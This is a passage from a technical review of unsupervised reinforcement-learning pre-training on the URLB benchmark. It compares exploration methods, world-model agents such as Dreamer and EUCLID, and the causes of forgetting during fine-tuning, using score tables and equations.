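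*Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to URLB's setting. It formulates fine-tuning as a trade-off between high return and staying close to the pre-trained policy in every state, because a limited number of steps leaves the agent little room to move away. A parameter $\beta$ sets the balance and depends on the number of fine-tuning steps, but its value is unknown. The penalty also changes with the policy, so the standard analysis for a fixed reward does not apply directly. The formulation describes what fine-tuning should optimise but does not bound how many of URLB's 100,000 steps a pre-trained actor and critic will save.

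## Does pre-training speed up learning? The argument and the benchmark results

The expectation that pre-training will save an agent many fine-tuning steps rests on an informal argument with four premises:

1. The physics stays the same from one task to the next.
2. Pursuing an intrinsic reward takes the agent to states that matter for later tasks.
3. The agent's weights store what it learns there.
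4. Fine-tuning keeps the useful part of what the weights store.

If all four premises hold, 100,000 steps of practice should achieve what would otherwise take many more. Laskin and colleagues also expected longer pre-training to make fine-tuning more efficient. This needs stronger premises, because the agent must keep finding useful states and retain what it learned earlier. For example, a walker might learn to balance in its first 100,000 steps of pre-training, then spend a million steps on somersaults. Learning to balance could still speed up fine-tuning, even if the extra million steps didn't help.

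URLB makes premise 1 true by design. Premise 2 fails for a walker that explores different postures on the floor. Premise 3 can fail even if the agent has visited every state, since a DDPG actor gives only one action for each observation, which reflects whatever the intrinsic reward favoured most recently. Premise 4 is doubtful because the critic starts fine-tuning with predictions of a different reward. Those predictions guide the actor's updates, so the first updates could ruin a good gait before the critic has learned what the task rewards.

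### Scores after two million steps

On the quadruped walking task, the benefit of pre-training depends strongly on the intrinsic reward. An agent that starts from random weights reaches a return of 229 after 100,000 steps. With 2 million steps of pre-training, RND reaches 826, Disagreement 721 and ICM 143. The standard errors lie between 19 and 57, so RND and Disagreement clearly helped, while ICM gave no benefit and may have done harm.

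RND's return of 826 is 95 percent of the expert's, with a twentieth of the rewarded steps, so the argument's first conclusion holds almost perfectly on this task. For a single task, pre-training and fine-tuning together use slightly more steps than training the expert, 2.1 million against 2 million. But four tasks can share one pre-training run, which brings the total to 2.4 million steps, against 8 million for four experts.

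The table gives average normalised scores, in percent, for agents that learn from joint readings. The scores are calculated from the returns that Laskin and colleagues published for each task.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | 70 | 23 | 59 | 51 |
| Disagreement | 72 | 75 | 63 | 70 |
| RND | 75 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
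| APT | 68 | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| ProtoRL | 63 | 48 | 61 | 57 |
| SMM | 73 | 30 | 22 | 42 |
| DIAYN | 58 | 59 | 10 | 42 |
| APS | 62 | 65 | 41 | 56 |

These averages and the percentages for images below use the expert returns that the CIC paper lists for DDPG on joint readings. Different expert returns would change the percentages but not which method did best on a given task.

No method solved the benchmark. Laskin and colleagues put the best score at 40 to 70 percent across both kinds of observation. Pre-trained agents had a higher average return than agents trained from scratch in 56 of the 96 comparisons (eight methods on twelve tasks). On the walker's flip task, the from-scratch baseline scored 538, more than any of the eight methods, although its lead over RND (515) and ICM (514) was within the noise.

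Most of the benefit from pre-training comes from the quadruped. The walker reaches 91 percent of the expert's return when it learns to stand from scratch, which leaves little room for improvement. The quadruped is harder to control and reaches 28 percent without pre-training, so it gains much more from 2 million steps of reward-free exploration.

The URLB paper says that no single method leads for both kinds of observation, and its tables support this. It also names APT and ProtoRL as the leaders for joint readings, but in its tables Disagreement and RND are about 10 points ahead of both, mostly because of their results on the quadruped.

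Competence-based methods did worst as a group, but their results varied widely between bodies. DIAYN did better than APT and ProtoRL on the quadruped. On the arm, it scored only 10 percent, compared with 49 percent for training from scratch. A policy that has learned to hold the arm in a few recognisable poses can start in a worse position than one with random weights, because it will probably miss the small rewarded region at first, and the small noise that DDPG adds to its actions may not be enough to find it.

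### Learning from images

Most methods' scores fell by 20 to 50 percent when they learned from camera images instead of joint readings, and Laskin and colleagues conclude that better representations are important for exploration. But the from-scratch baseline, which has no exploration phase, fell even further. On the walker, it dropped from 69 percent to 13, while Disagreement dropped from 72 to 40. Pre-training with Disagreement therefore added 3 points with joint readings and 27 with images. The lower scores are partly due to the harder learning problem, and they are compatible with a larger benefit from pre-training.

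The benefit of pre-training depends heavily on the method. When learning from images, APT, SMM and APS scored below the from-scratch baseline on every walker task. On the walk task, APT scored 35, compared with 141 for the baseline. Disagreement did well on the walker but scored slightly below the baseline on the quadruped, where it had been among the best methods when learning from joint readings.

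With image inputs, Disagreement beat ICM on all four walker tasks, and RND beat ICM on all four quadruped tasks. The paper names ICM as the leader for images, so its conclusion again doesn't match its tables. ICM was more consistent, though, since it stayed above the baseline on both the walker and the quadruped.

### Longer pre-training often makes the score worse

Laskin and colleagues plotted the score against the length of pre-training for each combination of method family, body and observation type, which gave 18 curves. In nine of them, the score stayed flat or fell as pre-training got longer. Laskin and colleagues call this potentially the biggest drawback of current methods.

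The most striking case is APS on the arm's top-right target, where fine-tuning reached a return of 186 after 100,000 steps of pre-training, 106 after 500,000, 101 after 1 million, and 81 after 2 million. The standard errors of the first and last results are 7 and 11, so noise can't explain the fall. Training from scratch scores 94, so 1.9 million additional steps of exploration took APS from well above the baseline to slightly below it.

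The next table averages all twelve tasks with joint readings, in percent of the expert's return. The from-scratch baseline is 49.

| Method | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 58 | 56 | 56 | 51 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 70 | 74 | 70 |
| RND | 62 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| APT | 61 | 59 | 58 | 59 |
| ProtoRL | 48 | 51 | 53 | 57 |
| SMM | 38 | 46 | 45 | 42 |
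| DIAYN | 35 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| APS | 74 | 65 | 59 | 56 |

Only ProtoRL and DIAYN improved at every snapshot. With a twentieth of the full pre-training budget, APS matched the best average that any method reached at any length, and it had the highest return at that snapshot on eight of the twelve tasks. Even after 2 million steps, APS has the highest return on the quadruped's run task, although its 465 is practically level with RND's 462 and Disagreement's 461. Laskin and colleagues' tables therefore contradict their statement that no competence-based method leads on any task.

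The effect of longer pre-training also differed by body. Averaged over the eight methods, the quadruped's score rose from 36 to 42, 48 and then 53 percent as pre-training got longer. The arm's score fell from 58 to 55, 52 and then 46, and ended below the from-scratch baseline. The walker's score peaked at 73 after 500,000 steps and ended at 68, one point below the baseline.

Grouping methods into families hides some of the variation in how longer pre-training affects them. ICM, Disagreement and RND share a curve for the quadruped, yet ICM fell from 30 to 23 percent while Disagreement rose from 32 to 75. The count of nine curves in 18 is therefore rough and probably understates this variation.

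Longer pre-training helped the better methods more often when agents learned from images. For example, RND's return on the quadruped's walk task rose from 154 at the first pre-training snapshot to 206, 274 and 294 at the next three. One plausible reason is that an image encoder needs a lot of data to tell postures apart, whereas joint readings provide that information from the start.

### Why would more practice hurt?

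One explanation is that the policy keeps seeking novelty and abandons its earlier behaviour. On a simple body, the useful movements may become familiar early, leaving only odd movements that no task rewards. The quadruped takes longer to master, so its useful movements would stay novel for longer, which fits the difference in results between the bodies. Researchers have tested part of this explanation in mazes, where several older methods ended pre-training with policies that covered less ground than random actions. Those experiments didn't fine-tune URLB's agents from successive snapshots, so they don't show that abandoned behaviour caused the decline on URLB.

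Laskin and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning procedure may be part of the problem. They think there are likely better strategies than copying the weights, especially for skill-based methods, but they did not investigate this in depth. If they are right, a later snapshot may contain more useful knowledge than an earlier one, but fine-tuning with DDPG may fail to use it.

A more specific version of this idea concerns the critic. After 2 million steps, its predictions may be so firmly fitted to the intrinsic reward, which is no longer used, that they take longer to correct than those of a critic trained for 100,000 steps. A network trained for a long time on changing targets may also be harder to retrain in general. Neither effect alone explains why the quadruped improved, since agents on all three bodies had the same number of updates, but the gain from exploring a difficult body could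 have outweighed the damage. Resetting the critic before fine-tuning from each snapshot would be a simple way to test whether the decline disappears.

In URLB's appendix, Laskin and colleagues attribute the poor results of competence-based methods to small skill spaces, since an agent with few skills can make them recognisable without leaving the floor. This may explain why these methods lag, but not the decline, because DIAYN improved throughout with just 16 skills, while APS, whose skill is a vector of ten continuous numbers, got worse.

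### CIC's reply on behalf of skills

CIC is the most direct test of the skill-space explanation. It keeps URLB's DDPG learner and budgets but uses 64-dimensional skills and an entropy reward. Laskin and colleagues ran CIC and the eight older methods on all twelve tasks with ten seeds each, or 1,080 runs in total.

Their main statistic is the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the best and worst quarter of a method's runs and averages the rest, in this case the middle 60 of 120. CIC's IQM was 0.77 on the normalised scale. This was 79 percent higher than the 0.43 for APS, the next best skill method, and 18 percent higher than the 0.65 for ProtoRL, the next best method overall.

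As the researchers had predicted, the skill dimension mattered. Before any fine-tuning, agents whose skill vectors had fewer than ten numbers performed poorly, and those with 64 did best. In a direct comparison of behaviours, DIAYN's skills froze the body in what the researchers call "yoga" poses, while CIC's included walking and flipping.

Removing either half of the method also hurt performance. In a three-seed test on the quadruped's stand task, the policy collapsed without the contrastive training, and also when the discriminator replaced entropy as the reward. The exact form of the reward mattered less. On the walker and quadruped, entropy alone averaged 0.78, and entropy plus a term for the discriminator's uncertainty averaged 0.77.

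APT is the best comparison for judging the effect of skills, because CIC is essentially APT with a skill input and contrastive training. APT's IQM was 0.65, lower than CIC's, so these additions seem to help. But APT beat CIC on three of the four quadruped tasks. CIC's advantage came from the walker and especially the arm, where APT's returns ranged from 73 to 103 and CIC's from 138 to 163.

The size of CIC's lead is less certain than 1,080 runs suggest, because the older methods scored very differently when the same group or other researchers reran them. The table shows returns on the quadruped's walk task after 2 million steps of pre-training, with ten seeds each. The last column comes from *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

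| Method | URLB | CIC paper | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 143 | 126 | 130 |
| Disagreement | 721 | 293 | 382 |
| RND | 826 | 536 | 545 |
| APT | 434 | 770 | – |
| ProtoRL | 403 | 412 | – |
| SMM | 184 | 80 | 94 |
| DIAYN | 406 | 576 | 525 |
| APS | 602 | 436 | – |
| CIC | – | 723 | 588 |

RND's score is 290 points lower in the second column than in the first, with standard errors of 19 and 39. Both studies used URLB's code and settings for the older methods, but random seeds alone are unlikely to produce such a gap. The two later columns agree much better with each other, which suggests that something in the code or set-up changed after the original runs.

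How much progress CIC represents depends on which baseline results it is compared with. CIC's plain average over the twelve tasks is 76 percent. In its own paper, the best older method averages 66 percent and Disagreement averages 51. In URLB's original results, Disagreement averages 70 percent, which would reduce CIC's lead to 6 points, and it reaches 74 after 1 million steps of pre-training. Ying and colleagues report similar returns for CIC, averaging 74 percent on the same tasks, well ahead of RND's 62.

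CIC therefore shows that a skill method can be among the best on URLB. All its experiments pre-train for 2 million steps before fine-tuning, so they don't test whether CIC also improves with longer pre-training.

### A policy that can keep more than one behaviour

Ying and colleagues address premise 3. A standard actor has one most likely action in each posture, so it can't represent two ways of moving from that posture, even if the replay buffer contains both. They replace this actor with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps. If two actions are common in the data, the policy can produce either.

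To train it, the algorithm takes a stored action $a$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$a^{(u)}=\alpha_u a+\sigma_u\varepsilon$$

The noise level $u$ runs from 0 (the original action) to 1 (almost pure noise), and $\alpha_u$ and $\sigma_u$ set the proportions. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the observation $o$. Its error is also the intrinsic reward:

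$$r^{\text{score}}(o,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,u}\Big[\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(a^{(u)},o,u)-\varepsilon\rVert^2\Big]$$

The network predicts poorly for observations and actions that are rare in the buffer, so the reward leads the agent to seek them out. An ordinary actor collects the data during pre-training because a diffusion policy needs several steps to produce each action. On URLB, the agent maximizes the sum of this reward and the RND reward.

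Fine-tuning then raises the probability of actions with high predicted return:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{pre}}(a\mid o)\,e^{Q(o,a)/\beta}$$

For example, suppose that in some posture the pre-trained policy steps sideways with probability 0.9 and forward with probability 0.1, and that the predicted returns are 0 and 2. The probability of stepping forward rises to 0.45 with $\beta=1$ and to 0.86 with $\beta=0.5$. If the pre-trained policy gives an action zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the action's return, so this method relies on pre-training to preserve many behaviours.

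Ying and colleagues tested the method on URLB's three bodies and a one-legged hopper, with ten seeds per task. It did best on the quadruped, where its return of 921 on the stand task equaled the expert's and its 750 on the walk task beat CIC's 588. It also beat CIC on all four hopper tasks. It was weak on the walker, scoring 272 on running and 427 on flipping, below the 325 and 538 that URLB reports for training from scratch. Its average over URLB's twelve tasks was 73 percent, about the same as CIC's 74 in the same experiments. These returns are from the best policy in each run, which may make all the scores in the comparison a little high.

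In one of their ablations, the diffusion agent used only RND's reward and still beat ordinary RND on all four quadruped tasks. The intrinsic reward was the same but the policy and fine-tuning method were different, so RND's exploration had been more useful than its URLB score showed. Because both the policy and the fine-tuning method changed, the experiment doesn't show whether premise 3 or premise 4 had been the weaker one. Adding the new reward improved the results further.

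The later version of this work, *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, claims state-of-the-art results, particularly in environments with complex structure. That qualification is consistent with the first version's results, which were strong on quadruped and weak on walker.

### Other recent results

Like some earlier methods, *SEMDICE* maximises entropy, but it does so for the states that a single policy visits, using data from older policies. Its policies, measured at successive snapshots, had the highest state entropy on all three of URLB's bodies. After 2 million steps of pre-training, they also adapted faster than the prediction-based and entropy-based methods in URLB. This supports premise 2, because the agent with the highest state entropy also learned quickly afterwards. The comparison used smaller networks than URLB's and included only the benchmark's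 original methods, so it doesn't show whether SEMDICE is better than CIC or the diffusion policy.

Work on skills has also continued with *AMPED* (2025), which treats exploration and skill diversity as separate aims that earlier methods failed to balance, and looks for better ways to combine them.

Among methods without a world model, the best averages on URLB's joint-reading tasks are in the mid-70s and have barely changed since CIC. *EUCLID*, which learns a world model, reports 104 percent with the same 100,000 fine-tuning steps, so the target can be reached.

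All these results stop after 100,000 steps of practice, and the pre-trained agents' lead could disappear if the from-scratch agent had more time. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* tested much longer budgets on 2,048 grid-world environments. Its agent, which pre-trains on goals it sets for itself, stayed ahead of training from scratch for up to 1 billion steps of fine-tuning, both on average and among the lower-scoring environments. In some of the tests, DIAYN had a slight early lead over training from scratch but soon lost it.

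## What is carried over from pre-training: policy, critic, world model and skills

When fine-tuning begins, URLB's agent keeps its encoder, actor and critic but discards its replay buffer. All three networks learned from the intrinsic reward, but the change of reward harms some more than others.

The critic transfers worst because it predicts future intrinsic reward, and a posture that leads to a lot of novelty may not lead to any task reward. The scale of its predictions can also be wrong. If the intrinsic reward averages 1 per step, a critic with a discount of 0.99 predicts returns of about 100, but for an arm that earns nothing outside a small target region, the correct prediction in most postures is close to 0. The actor learns only from the critic, so it keeps moving toward novel states until the critic's predictions have adjusted to the task reward.

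The pre-trained actor can reach unfamiliar states. On the quadruped's walk task, almost any movement changes the reward, so an actor that can already roll over and half stand collects useful data from its first episode. An arm with a small target may gain nothing from large movements, because they can carry the gripper past it. What the actor has learned may also be narrow. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* compares pre-trained policies as starting points for DDPG in its simulated room, and those from the older methods transferred poorly even in that room.

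Rajeswar and colleagues point out that in URLB's image-based agents, every pre-trained component depends on the reward, even the encoder, although a camera image looks the same whatever the task. A world model depends on the reward much less, because it learns from what happens next, and the physics doesn't change with the task. ICM and Disagreement also train networks to predict the next observation, but they use them only to compute the intrinsic reward, and URLB doesn't pass them on to the fine-tuned agent.

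### Pre-training a world model

Rajeswar and colleagues tested an agent that keeps a world model. They used the same images and step budgets as URLB but replaced DrQ-v2 with DreamerV2, a later version of the Dreamer agent. Its world model compresses each situation into a model state $z_t$. One network predicts the next model state from the current one and the action, another corrects that prediction once the new image arrives, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the model state. The actor and critic then learn from sequences of up to 15 steps that the world model predicts. To learn a task this way, the agent also needs a reward predictor, a network that estimates the reward in a predicted state.

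They pre-trained this agent with seven different intrinsic rewards and also with random actions. Six of the rewards were those of ICM, RND, APT, DIAYN, APS and Plan2Explore. The seventh was Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS):

$$r_t^{\text{LBS}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},e_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction before the new image arrives, $q$ is the estimate afterwards, and $e_t$ is the encoded image. The reward is large if the image changes the estimate a lot.

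With DrQ-v2, only the prediction-based methods improved with longer pre-training, and only slightly. With Dreamer, all families of methods improved overall. When pre-training with the full method was later extended from 2 million to 5 million steps, scores kept rising, especially up to 4 million. The only drops were small and came between 4 and 5 million steps, for Plan2Explore on the walker and APS on the arm. Long exploration therefore doesn't have to make an agent worse at later tasks, as it often did in URLB. But Dreamer also differs from DrQ-v2 in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the world model made the difference.

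The best way to explore also depended on the body. Prediction and entropy rewards worked best on the walker and quadruped, while random actions and skill-based methods worked best on the arm.

### Which weights to keep

To find out which parts matter, Rajeswar and colleagues copied different sets of pre-trained networks into the agent before fine-tuning and started the others from random weights. They repeated this with every intrinsic reward:

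- The world model gave the largest improvement.
- The critic consistently made results worse.
- The actor helped slightly on the walker and a great deal on the quadruped, but did harm on the arm.

These results are what one would expect from how each network learned. They also fit the pattern in URLB, where pre-training helped the quadruped most and often hurt performance on the arm.

The researchers thought the pre-trained actor hurt performance on the arm because reward was sparse. They tested this by changing the size of the rewarded region while keeping the maximum reward the same. The smaller the region, the more starting from the pre-trained actor hurt performance. In videos of exploration, the pre-trained actor often moved the arm far from its starting position, usually away from the target, while a random actor kept it closer. The test supports their explanation because it used the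 same arm throughout. It does not show that a pre-trained actor must fail whenever reward is sparse, since an actor that moved to the edge of the arm's reach might find a target there sooner.

Their final method always keeps the world model and discards the critic. It keeps the actor for the walker and quadruped but discards it for the arm. With Plan2Explore, this raised the score to 83.1 percent, from 76.6 percent when the agent kept all its weights. But a URLB agent doesn't know before fine-tuning whether its task has dense or sparse reward. The researchers used their knowledge of the benchmark's tasks to decide whether to keep the actor, so someone with an unfamiliar task would have to guess or use some of the agent's practice to find out.

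### Dyna-MPC: planning with the model

A Dreamer agent normally uses its world model to train the actor, then lets the actor choose each action directly. The model can also help at the moment of choice, by predicting the results of several possible plans. This is model predictive control (MPC), and Rajeswar and colleagues combined it with Dreamer's learning in imagination in a method they call Dyna-MPC. At every step in the environment, the agent does the following:

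1. It starts from the current model state $z_t$ and a normal distribution over the next five actions, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each.
2. It draws 512 sequences of five actions from that distribution. The actor proposes a few more, about 5 percent as many.
3. The world model imagines the outcome of each sequence. The agent estimates the return from the predicted rewards and the critic's values:

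$$V_t^{\lambda}=r_t+\gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(z_{t+1})+\lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

4. It keeps the 64 sequences $\Pi_i$ with the highest estimated returns $V_i$ and moves the distribution towards them:

$$\rho_i=\frac{e^{\tau V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau V_j}},\qquad \mu=\sum_i\rho_i\Pi_i,\qquad \sigma=\max\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\rho_i(\Pi_i-\mu)^2},\;0.1\Big)$$

5. After 12 rounds of steps 2 to 4, it draws an action for the current step from the final distribution and carries it out. It then discards the rest of the plan, but uses the means, shifted by one step, as a starting point for the next one.

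In step 3, $v$ is the critic and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The critic also supplies the value of everything after the fifth action, so the model doesn't have to predict far ahead, where its errors would build up.

For step 4, suppose only two sequences remain. One begins with a torque of 0.2 and has an estimated return of 1, and the other begins with 0.8 and has an estimated return of 3. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The new mean torque is 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The next round's samples will therefore be mostly near the better plan but can still reach the other.

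Earlier methods also combined an actor with a planner, but they trained the actor and critic off-policy on real transitions. Almost none are available at the start of fine-tuning, because URLB empties the buffer. Dyna-MPC instead trains both networks on transitions generated by the pre-trained world model, so they can learn a lot from little real experience. In tests with all the intrinsic rewards, adding the planner raised the average score for each body.

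### From 18 to 94 percent with images

The table shows how the scores from Rajeswar and colleagues build up. They scored each agent after 100,000 steps of practice with camera images, and the pre-trained agents had first explored for 2 million steps.

| Agent | Reward in pre-training | Score, percent |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | None | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | None | 28.2 |
| DrQ-v2 | Disagreement | 39.0 |
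| Dreamer, keeping all weights | Plan2Explore | 76.6 |
| Dreamer, keeping selected weights | Plan2Explore | 83.1 |
| Dreamer, selected weights and Dyna-MPC | Plan2Explore | 88.9 |
| Dreamer, selected weights and Dyna-MPC | LBS | 93.6 |

Starting from random weights, Dreamer scores about 10 points higher than DrQ-v2. Pre-training with Disagreement adds 21 points to DrQ-v2, while pre-training with Plan2Explore adds 48 to Dreamer. Both methods use nearly the same reward, based on disagreement among predictors, so the extra benefit probably comes mainly from what the agent can keep from pre-training and how it uses it. Some of it may also come from better exploration, because Plan2Explore can look for disagreement in imagined futures before it acts.

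The table uses two scales, one based on URLB's expert and one on the Dreamer expert, but this hardly affects the comparison. When both methods are measured against URLB's experts, the full method scores about 95 percent and Disagreement still scores 39 percent.

The full method averages 102 percent of the Dreamer expert's score on the walker, 91 percent on the quadruped and 87 percent on the arm. Running is the weakest task for both legged bodies, at 82 percent for the walker and 71 percent for the quadruped. On the walker's flip task, the agent earned 938 with 100,000 rewarded steps, while the expert earned 778 with 2 million. An expert trained only on the task reward can learn a mediocre way of doing the task, so an agent that matches it may not have reached the best possible return.

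LBS contributed the last 5 points, and a correlation analysis in the same study may explain why. The pre-trained agents also still outperformed agents trained from scratch for 100,000 steps when the researchers altered the agents' bodies and added delays.

### EUCLID and the mismatch problem

*EUCLID*, published around the same time, starts from a related problem with pre-trained policies. In its example, a robot arm has to reach a brick. Policies saved after 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million pre-training steps each covered a different part of the space. Only the policy from 500,000 steps helped with the task, because it happened to be moving near the brick. By 2 million steps, the arm had taken up other behaviour. This is direct evidence that longer pre-training can hurt because the policy loses useful behaviour as it explores, although it comes from only three snapshots on one task.

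EUCLID's developers call this the mismatch issue. Their remedy is to pre-train a model of the dynamics alongside the exploring policy, and then to plan with it during fine-tuning. The model builds on TD-MPC, an agent that learns and plans in a compressed state space. Its dynamics network $D$ has to predict the encoded version of the next observation, and the most heavily weighted part of its loss is

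$$\lVert D(z_t,a_t)-\bar f(o_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is a slow copy of the encoder. Unlike Dreamer, EUCLID doesn't reconstruct the observation itself. The total loss also has smaller terms for predicting reward and value, so the intrinsic reward does have some influence on the encoder.

A single network may not accurately model everything a body can do, so EUCLID gives the dynamics network four output branches, called heads, on top of shared layers. Pre-training switches to a new head, with its own exploration policy, every 500,000 steps. An extra term in the objective is meant to keep each policy different from the average of the policies so far. As a result, one head may learn mostly about tumbling and another about standing.

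At the start of fine-tuning, the agent runs one full episode with each head and its policy, then keeps only the pair with the highest task reward. For the walker, these four episodes take 4,000 of its 100,000 steps. The agent can therefore use behaviour from earlier in pre-training, which an ordinary URLB agent would have overwritten before its final snapshot was saved.

The table gives average normalised scores in percent for agents that learn from joint readings. TD-MPC starts from random weights, and the other agents pre-train for 2 million steps.

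| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 82.2 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| TD-MPC, from scratch | 101.4 | 74.7 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| EUCLID with one head | 104.3 | 93.1 | 103.3 | 100.2 |
| EUCLID | 104.6 | 97.6 | 109.7 | 104.0 |

EUCLID reaches URLB's target, but TD-MPC without pre-training also reaches it on the walker and beats CIC by 11 points overall. So almost half of EUCLID's lead over CIC comes from a better learner. Pre-training adds about 16 points to TD-MPC, nearly all on the quadruped and the arm. The extra heads add about 4 points, but the error margins overlap, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the model itself.

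Carrying over a model also made the choice of exploration method much less important. On the quadruped's walk task, Disagreement, APT and DIAYN had returns of 721, 434 and 406 in URLB. With a one-headed EUCLID in place of URLB's learner, they had 874, 864 and 859, compared with 710 for TD-MPC from scratch. On the arm, DIAYN's returns rose from 11–31 to 179–197, level with or slightly above training from scratch, so its exploration was good enough to train a useful model despite its very poor results in URLB.

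EUCLID also improved with longer pre-training on most tasks. It did worse than its from-scratch version only on the quadruped, after 100,000 steps of exploration. On the humanoid, a harder body with 21 joints, EUCLID learned well on all three tasks, while methods without a world model made little progress. A version that collected its pre-training data with random actions did worse as tasks got harder, so the data has to be reasonably varied.

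### The studies disagree about the actor and critic

In *EUCLID*'s ablation, keeping the pre-trained dynamics model and actor helped on every body, including the arm. Keeping the critic helped on some bodies, and keeping all three components worked best overall. Rajeswar and colleagues, however, found that keeping the actor hurt performance on the arm and that keeping the critic hurt it on every body.

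The role of the actor may explain part of this. In EUCLID, the pre-trained policy supplies a few candidate plans, and the planner can ignore them when the world model predicts that another plan will do better, so a bad actor does little harm. In a Dreamer agent without a planner, the actor chooses every action and so determines which data the agent collects. The two studies also differ in their observations, learners and critic training, and neither tested the other's set-up. The evidence for keeping a world model is strong because both studies support it, but the evidence on the critic depends on the rest of the system.

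An older experiment by Liu and Abbeel gives limited evidence for keeping the critic. After pre-training APT on Atari games, they compared an agent that kept the final layers of its actor and critic with one that had both reset. They report that keeping the layers gave better results in four of five games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where the scores were 2,827 and 1,725. However, the experiment used only three seeds per game, and because it reset the actor and critic together, useful behaviour in the actor could have made up for a misleading critic.

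Liu and Abbeel expect the answer to vary with the task. Their fine-tuning works best when the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards have a similar scale, and they think a difference in scale may explain APT's weaker results in games with frequent rewards. They suggest that starting the actor and critic from scratch might be better when the difference is large.

### How an agent chooses a skill

A skill-based agent carries over a family of policies, one for each skill vector. URLB allows 4,000 steps for choosing a skill, which CIC uses to try a grid of skills and keep the one that earns the most reward.

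The grid is very coarse. For comparison, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) uses a version with ten evenly spaced vectors, from all zeros to all ones. All the numbers in a vector are equal, so the search covers a single line through the space of skills. A full grid would be too large to search, since even two settings for each of CIC's 64 numbers would give more than $10^{19}$ combinations. Trying more skills also uses more of the practice budget. Ten full walker episodes would take 10,000 steps, a tenth of the total.

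Intrinsic reward matching avoids these trials. During pre-training, CIC's discriminator learns to score how well a transition fits a skill. For any fixed skill $w$, this score works like a reward function, $R^{\text{int}}_w$, and the agent already has a policy trained for it. Adeniji and colleagues search for the skill whose reward function is most like that of the task:

$$w^\star=\arg\min_w D\big(R^{\text{int}}_w,R^{\text{ext}}\big),\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

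Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation ignores differences in scale, so a skill reward between 0 and 1 can match a task reward between 0 and 100. Before computing the correlation, the method transforms both rewards to remove differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for progress towards a goal. The complete distance is called EPIC.

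Adeniji and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms after 2 million steps of CIC pre-training. On a block-pushing task, the skill chosen by reward matching scored 80.2 before any fine-tuning, compared with 72.1 for grid search, 74.3 for trying ten random skills in the environment, and 51.5 for a single random skill. On a simpler reaching task, grid search scored 97.3, slightly ahead of reward matching at 95.9, and a random skill scored 16.7. In a simulated kitchen, reward matching and trials in the environment were about equal on most tasks. The choice of skill clearly matters, but the main benefit of reward matching is that it reduces practice in the environment. These averages come from only three seeds.

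The saving depends on having the reward function itself, since the method has to compute rewards for transitions the agent never made. A URLB agent receives rewards only for what it does. Adeniji and colleagues also sample plausible states within known limits of the arm's workspace, and they note that the method works best when the reward gives guidance throughout the space. If reward appeared only at a small target, the method would have little to match, and trying skills in the environment also works badly in that case.

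### Forgetting during fine-tuning

A network that starts with useful weights can still lose them. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The paper's method, ELLM, prompts a language model for sensible goals, such as chopping a tree, and rewards the agent for achieving them. The agent learns with a Deep Q-Network, which predicts the return of each available action, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

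Fine-tuning the pre-trained agents on particular Crafter tasks worked poorly for every method tried, including pre-training on the game's true list of goals. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned everything useful, even how to move around to interact with objects.

Du and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations were too high. Suppose it predicts a return of 60 for walking to a tree and 55 for standing still. The new task gives no reward for either, so each time the agent walks, its prediction for walking falls. Once that prediction drops below 55, standing still looks better, although the agent has learned nothing good about it. The agent then acts as if its skills were worthless when the reward has only become rarer.

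Lowering the learning rate, freezing early layers and rescaling rewards each helped a little, but these remedies also made learning slower or left the agent with a worse final result than training from scratch. The failure after rescaling suggests that reward scale is only part of the problem. If rewards were dense in pre-training but rare in the task, the agent would still receive less reward than it had learned to predict, even after rescaling.

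Fine-tuning worked much better for ELLM in Housekeep, where a simulated robot tidies a house. The goals the language model suggested were close to the task, so there was less to unlearn. Results from the two environments suggest that fine-tuning works when the intrinsic reward resembles the task reward, but general-purpose exploration doesn't guarantee that resemblance.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* describes another way a policy can forget. Suppose a pre-trained policy is perfect in the later part of a task but weak near the start. At first the agent never gets past the start, so all its new data comes from there. Training on this data also changes the network's behaviour in later states, and the agent may no longer be able to handle those states when it reaches them. Methods that help preserve the agent's earlier knowledge improved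 fine-tuning in all the paper's environments and doubled the best previous result for neural networks on NetHack, a long and difficult computer game.

That policy can already do part of the task, which few reward-free agents can. Still, a walker in URLB could forget in the same way. It might learn to balance at speed during pre-training, then spend its first fine-tuning episodes near the floor. Since URLB empties the buffer, there would be no old data about moving fast to help preserve that skill.

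### Keeping the old policy as a guide

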